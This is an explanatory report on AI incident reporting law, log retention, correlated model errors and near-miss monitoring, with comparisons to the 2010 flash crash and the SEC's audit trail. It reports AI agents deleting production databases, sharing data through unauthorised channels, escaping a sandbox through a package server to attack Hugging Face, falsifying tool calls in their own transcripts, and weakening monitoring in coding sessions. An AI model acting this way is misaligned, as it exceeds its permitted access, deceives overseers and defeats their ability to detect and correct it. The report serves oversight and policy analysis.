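Under the AI Act, a serious incident leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reporting deadlines range from 2 to 15 days (Jones Walker, 2025). A company generally has 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

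Article 73 also protects evidence. After an incident, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It does not have to wait for their permission, so the rule should not delay an urgent repair by much. However, the rule mentions only the provider, so a hospital or bank that restores a backup over its own damaged data could destroy equally important evidence without breaking the rule.

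Sources disagree about when Article 73 starts to apply. Pustozerova and colleagues give 2 August 2026 and write that the Omnibus postponed the requirements in Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which supports their reading. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the postponed dates for incident reports too. The difference may have little practical effect, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III and Latvijas Banka lists them as postponed. A provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until those rules apply.

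*Article 73* required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. It published only a draft, on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the code states explicitly what Article 12 only implies, that investigators cannot reconstruct an incident entirely from information gathered afterwards.

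### Liability when evidence is missing

The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, may do more than the AI Act to encourage good record-keeping, because it covers nearly all commercial software. It lets a person claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Under Article 9, someone who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption, and the claimant must still prove the damage.

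Deleting logs early would be a risky way for a company to try to avoid the presumption, even though the article refers to evidence "at its disposal". A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question, and the directive's preamble gives the absence of legally required logging as an example of such a breach. In a case of great technical complexity, the court can presume a defect when the claimant shows that one is likely, and a manufacturer without logs would have little evidence to rebut that presumption.

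The directive protects only individuals. It covers injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. If it had applied to the deletions of 2025 and 2026, the owner of the personal website might have had a claim, but PocketOS, a company that lost business data, would not have. Businesses have to rely on their contracts, so it is worth negotiating a right to the provider's logs before a failure.

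### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws cover a much smaller group. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or warn an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

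One kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The falsified tool calls at OpenAI might qualify, since the tests were designed to measure hacking, not deception. But the developer is the first to judge the level of risk, and it holds nearly all the evidence.

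New York's RAISE Act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Before an incident occurs, such audits could test whether a developer's logs are complete, which a duty to report incidents afterwards cannot do.

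California's law does not specify what an agent's log must contain or how long to keep it. A deletion like Replit's or PocketOS's would fall far below the law's reporting threshold.

### Whether six months is enough

Keeping records for six months would have been more than enough for the retailer, but probably not for Anthropic to trace the January break-in that it discovered in August. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory gradually, so that the earliest records expire before anyone recognises the attack. Bias in a hiring system could take even longer to detect, because the pattern may show only across a year or more of decisions.

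The time limits for legal claims are also much longer. Under the Product Liability Directive, a person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity, but generally no later than ten years after the product went on the market. The AI Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years. An investigator in the third year might therefore have documentation of how the system was supposed to work but no record of what it did.

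Six months is the minimum. Articles 19 and 26(6) require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and an authority could reasonably expect a longer one for a system whose errors surface slowly. Storage cost is a weak argument against keeping logs longer. For the company with 10,000 agent runs a day, keeping full transcripts for three years instead of six months would raise the storage bill from about $292 to $1,750 a month.

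Privacy is a better reason to delete records, and both articles let data protection law set a different period. A company could delete full transcripts after six months unless they are needed for an investigation, but keep a 2 KB entry for each run with the model version, the approver's role and identifiers for the artifacts. Ten years of these entries would take up 73 GB and cost less than $2 a month to store. They would not be enough to explain a fault in an old script, but investigators could use them to find other artifacts from the same model.

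### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The need to preserve evidence can conflict with a promise to delete data, as it did when The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence, but OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

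The publishers had reason for concern because OpenAI controlled the evidence and could not restore deleted conversations. But the order covered the private conversations of a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the case and had reason to believe that deleted chats would disappear. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June over OpenAI's objection.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI could resume its usual deletions, but it had to keep what it had already preserved and continue saving logs from accounts the publishers had identified. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld this order in January 2026.

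A sample can show how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, but it would rarely help someone investigating a single faulty artifact, who needs the run that produced it. An order limited to named accounts and dates would preserve that evidence without stopping the deletion of everyone else's data, provided that the investigator acts before the normal deletion date.

The order did not affect business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their prompts and replies. These customers had the strongest privacy, but OpenAI had no copy to check their records against. If their own logs were missing or false, nobody could recover what the model had written.

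## Signals of risk that no single log shows

A company can keep a perfect record of its own agents and still miss a danger that is building across many companies. This danger is often called systemic risk, a term with two senses. In finance and engineering, it means the risk that a failure spreads through connected parts of a system or strikes many similar parts at once. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) defines it as widespread instability that comes from correlated behaviour and impairs a system's normal functioning. In the EU AI Act, it means the risk that the most capable general-purpose models cause large-scale harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. A model that helped one person make a biological weapon would pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense even if no other system failed.

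Even a complete log from one company may not reveal a fault or an attack that spans several companies. Suppose ten retailers use agents built on the same model, and an update makes the model slightly more likely to merge the records of people who share a telephone number. Each retailer's log is accurate but contains only a couple of bad merges, which look like chance errors. Similarly, someone planning an attack could put harmless-looking questions to several companies' agents, and no single log would contain the whole plan.

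### Pooling the counts

Suppose each of the ten retailers normally has an average of 0.5 odd events a month, and this month each has two. If events happen independently and at a steady average rate λ, the chance of exactly k events in a month is e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!, which is called the Poisson distribution. For one retailer, λ is 0.5:

P(2 or more) = 1 − e^(−0.5)(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09

A retailer would therefore have a month like this about once a year by luck, and could reasonably ignore it. But the ten retailers together had 20 events when 5 were expected. With λ = 5, the chance of 20 or more is about 3 in 10 million. Something has almost certainly changed, though we can't tell what from the count alone.

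The calculation assumes that each alert comes from a separate fault. If each fault sets off four alerts, the 20 alerts represent only five faults, compared with an expected 1.25, and the chance rises to about 1 in 110. The retailers also need to define an odd event the same way and estimate the usual rate accurately. If the group's true average were 10 a month instead of 5, the chance would be about 1 in 290.

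Pooling also catches more increases in the event rate, with fewer false alarms. If a single retailer investigates whenever it has three or more events in a month, it will have a false alarm in 1.4% of normal months and catch a fourfold rise in the rate in only 32% of the months when one occurs. If the group investigates whenever it has 12 or more events in a month, it will have a false alarm in 0.5% of normal months and catch the same rise 98% of the time.

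A neutral body would need only each company's count, its number of agent runs and the model version, so the retailers would not have to exchange transcripts. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), which models millions of AI financial advisers built on a few models, includes a privacy-preserving method for measuring how correlated the advisers' behaviour is.

### What makes a signal useful

A useful signal changes before the harm happens. For example, a count of blocked attempts to delete a database might give a warning, whereas a count of deleted databases rises only after the damage is done. The signal also needs a denominator, such as the number of runs, so that growing use is not mistaken for growing risk. It must also account for severity, because a steady total can hide a change in the mix of minor and serious events.

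After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning text from one of the training runs behind the research model that did most of the damage. It measured how often agents communicated through channels they were not supposed to use. Serious cases, such as agents sharing data with one another without permission, became sharply more frequent during training, but the overall rate stayed roughly flat, so anyone monitoring only that rate would have missed the change.

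Suppose agents send 1,000 unauthorised messages in every 100,000 runs, both early and late in training, but the number of serious ones rises from 5 to 50. The total would not show this tenfold increase. A company could combine minor and serious messages in a weighted index, but the result would depend on how many minor messages it considered equal to a serious one. Reporting the serious cases separately avoids that choice.

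OpenAI's finding is limited because the company looked back at one training run, already knowing what kind of behaviour to search for. Its report also plots the serious cases on an enlarged scale without giving the rates in the text. The same review found that agents' attempts to probe systems outside their task also increased during a training run. Tracking either measure at the time could have warned OpenAI before the July attack.

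People and models can both distort a signal. If a company pays bonuses to teams with few incidents, staff may stop reporting them. If developers penalise a model in training for messages that a monitor flags as serious, the model may learn to word them differently. The company should therefore keep at least one measure that affects neither bonuses nor training.

A signal is also of little use unless someone has decided in advance what level requires action and what to do. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of its early signals could have triggered a faster response. It is now developing rules for which behaviours staff must escalate and how they must respond at each level of severity. For training runs, it plans separate thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during the run and correcting it before the next one. OpenAI has published no numerical values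 for these thresholds, so outsiders cannot judge whether they would have stopped the training in May.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Pooled signals matter more if different companies' agents tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

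Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. This comparison with random guessing overstates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using other models' mistakes on the same question as the baseline.

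Later studies found similar patterns in more practical tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at between 0.1 and 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors explain part of that gap, but so does giving weak models the same vote as strong ones.

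Ross and colleagues show why adding more models may not help much. If σ² is the variance of one model's error, ρ the average correlation between models and N the number of models, then:

Variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. With three forecasters, the variance of the average is 85% of a single forecaster's at a correlation of 0.77, and 47% at a correlation of 0.2. In Ross and colleagues' test, seven models made trading decisions in 64 situations, and averaging even an unlimited number of such models would have reduced the variance by only about half. More capable models were also more closely correlated, but this result is less certain than one from 21 independent observations, because its 21 pairs all come from the same seven models.

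Correlated behaviour is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with a known true value for one asset and found that prices followed it more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. They then gave every AI trader eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

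That was a severe test, because all the traders received the same false comments and an instruction to use the lower value. But the outdated wiki page misled the retailer's agent in much the same way. An auditor who read any one trader's transcript would find a reasonable response to the information that trader had. The auditor would need to read many traders' transcripts to see that they had all received the same false comments.

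Shared errors also weaken checks that use a second model. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself. A company that buys its monitor from a different provider gets less protection than it might expect. As a partial remedy, Tieman and Markou measure how much structure two models' responses share by testing how well the responses compress together. They had groups of five models, drawn from a pool of 38, answer by majority vote. Groups chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. The test used closed questions with known answers, so it is unclear whether the method would help with long agent tasks.

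In hiring, one person could be rejected by every employer. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed a quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% when employers picked applicants at random. Random choice is an unrealistic alternative, however, since human recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using a single algorithm everywhere raises the risk of such exclusion, and warn against relying on the analogy with single-crop farming. The studies of correlated errors show that models often fail together, but how much harm this causes depends on how people use the models.

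### The flash crash of 2010

Finance has the best-documented case of automated systems failing together. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered shortly afterwards, according to *Statement Regarding the Order Approving an Amendment* (Crenshaw, 2023). Caroline Crenshaw wrote the statement as a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator.

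According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader triggered the crash by using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track a share index. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the agency that regulates futures, puts their value at over $4 billion in *Crash Cart*. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other traders had exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster into a falling market. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the fall to other markets within minutes. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

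An auditor with only the selling program's log would have found that it had followed its instructions. To explain the crash, which lasted minutes, regulators had to combine prices, volumes and orders from many markets. Crenshaw writes that in the ten days after the crash, the SEC gathered data on more than 19 billion shares traded that day, and on each exchange's best quotes for over 7,800 securities at every millisecond. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), the regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and their final report on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash.

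### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC responded with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of orders and trades in US shares and options. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that combining the older sources was slow and prone to error. Investigators need a shared field to link two records of the same order, and some sources had none. The AI Act's logging duties don't require a shared field either.

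The SEC adopted the rule for the database in 2012 and approved a plan in 2016. The exchanges declared the database complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. In 2016 the SEC estimated that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges first budgeted over $248 million for 2025. After cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million.

Much of the increase in cost came from growth in trading. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. On those figures, the cost per million records fell from a projected $3.80 to about $1.60, while the total cost more than quadrupled. A shared log of AI agents' actions could face similar growth.

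Privacy caused a separate dispute, because a record of every investor's trades would be valuable to thieves. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the American Securities Association, an industry group, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". In *CAT Should Be Modified to Cease Collecting Personal Information on Retail Investors*, Cook also argued for removing such data, even though he heads FINRA, which supervises brokers and uses the audit trail.

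In 2020 the SEC dropped the requirement to collect social security numbers and dates of birth, and in February 2025 it dropped the requirement to collect names, addresses and birth years of US investors. Crenshaw sharply criticised the 2025 decision in a statement titled "Declawing the CAT", according to CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). In January 2026 the SEC made both changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal data already collected. Regulators can still follow an order across markets, but to find out who placed it they have to send requests to brokers through an older, slower system. Keeping personal data out of the audit trail does limit what a single theft could expose.

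On 20 November 2026 the SEC also proposed to take over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for it. The SEC would run it directly, with money from Congress, and cut the database's costs by more than $100 million a year. The public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favours limited government, wants the SEC to abolish the database because regulators reconstructed the flash crash without it. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stronger financial regulation, urges the SEC not to dismantle it any further. Cato is right that regulators could explain the crash without the database, but they took five months, which is a long time if the same fault could recur the next day. Neither argument settles whether faster answers are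 worth $156 million a year. That would require comparing similar investigations with and without the database.

The audit trail also helps mainly to explain events after they happen. For AI agents, a cheaper first step would be to agree on common identifiers and event definitions, and let each company keep its own logs until an investigator needs them. This would avoid a large central store of personal data, but would work only if companies kept their logs long enough.

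### What financial authorities measure

Some authorities are now looking for signs of AI-related risk before a crash. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, sets out possible indicators in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It distinguishes direct indicators, which measure a weakness itself, from proxies, which give indirect evidence of it.

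| Concern | Possible indicator | Type | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of AI | Share of institutions that use it, by purpose and type of model | Direct | Authorities define AI differently |
| Spread of AI | AI-related patents and job advertisements | Proxy | Neither shows whether an institution relies on AI for important work |
| Dependence on a few providers | Number of critical services that rely on the same AI provider | Direct | Surveys alone may not reveal which services are critical |
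| Traders acting alike | Number of institutions that use each common model or data source | Proxy | The same model can behave differently with different instructions |
| Traders acting alike | Link between AI use and price movements | Proxy | Other causes can move prices at the same time |

The board found no direct indicator available for traders reacting in the same way at once, the danger that caused the most damage in the flash crash. It also notes that little evidence yet shows AI affecting markets through such correlations. This is only mildly reassuring, because few authorities collect data that could reveal such an effect.

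The board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Fewer than half of respondents collected data on AI every year, and none collected it more often. An annual survey would be too slow to detect a fault like the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, which OpenAI released and withdrew within a week. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about their use of AI every two weeks, but its coverage of the largest financial institutions is uneven.

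Even within one country, banks classify models differently. When they buy a model and modify it, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own. If 20 banks used modified versions of the same model and half called it their own, an authority would count only ten that depend on the provider, although a fault in the original model could affect all 20. Most reporting is also voluntary, so the banks with the weakest records may be the least likely to respond, and many AI providers are outside the authorities' jurisdiction.

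The board recommends short, regular surveys and better data sharing between authorities. These would make the numbers more comparable, but most of the indicators still lack a threshold at which an authority would act. For example, the number of banks using the same model could rise from 10 to 50 without anyone having decided beforehand how many was too many.

### Incident counts and near misses

A company can use incident collections to learn about kinds of failure it has not yet experienced. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR grades each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits. Both were present in 25 of the 44 cases, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor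 or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents came closer to defeating such monitoring when they falsified tool calls in their own transcripts.

The collection cannot show how common such behaviour is. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 instances of successful cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and 3 from OpenAI, so the split partly reflects how much each company publishes. The last two came from anonymous companies. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

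Public databases based on news articles have similar gaps, and their errors can spread into official monitoring. The Financial Stability Board lists the OECD's incident monitor as a possible source on AI-related cyber incidents. An authority that relied on that monitor's entry on PocketOS would count data as lost even though it was recovered.

Even an accurate incident count needs exposure data, a measure of how much activity could have led to an incident. Suppose a database lists 20 incidents from 1 million agent runs one year and 60 from 6 million the next. The count has tripled, but the rate has halved, from 20 per million runs to 10. The count would also triple if companies began to report 30% of their incidents instead of 10% and nothing else changed. Someone with only the two counts cannot tell either case from a real increase in danger.

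OraCore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that partly addresses this problem. The researchers searched more than 180,000 transcripts that users posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour. These cases increased 4.9-fold over the period, while online discussion of scheming increased only 1.7-fold, so growing public attention probably does not explain the whole rise. But the amount of discussion does not measure how much people used agents, and they may have been running far more of them, on longer jobs, by the end of the period.

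A rate per session is more informative. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of coding sessions in one dataset. Researchers can compare that rate over time if later samples come from similar users and tasks. They cannot use it to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

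Near misses could reveal risks before serious harm occurs. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation, health care and industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, and use them to review single cases and look for patterns. The laws on AI incidents mostly require reports only after serious harm. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

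OpenAI's timeline shows what a log of near misses might have revealed. On 8 May 2026, an agent without internet access tried and failed to get online through the server that supplied software packages. On 12 May, an agent in another training run left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents were sharing information there and had used the server to reach the internet. These events came from different runs, so each transcript contained only a small part of the pattern. A shared log organised by server would have listed them together more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

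A rise in reports to a near-miss scheme may mean that staff have become better at noticing problems or less afraid to mention them. Companies that treat every rise as a failure will probably receive fewer reports. Near-miss reports are therefore more useful for finding causes than for comparing companies. To measure a trend as well, the people running the scheme would need the number of runs and tool calls for each model version, which model providers already have in their billing records.
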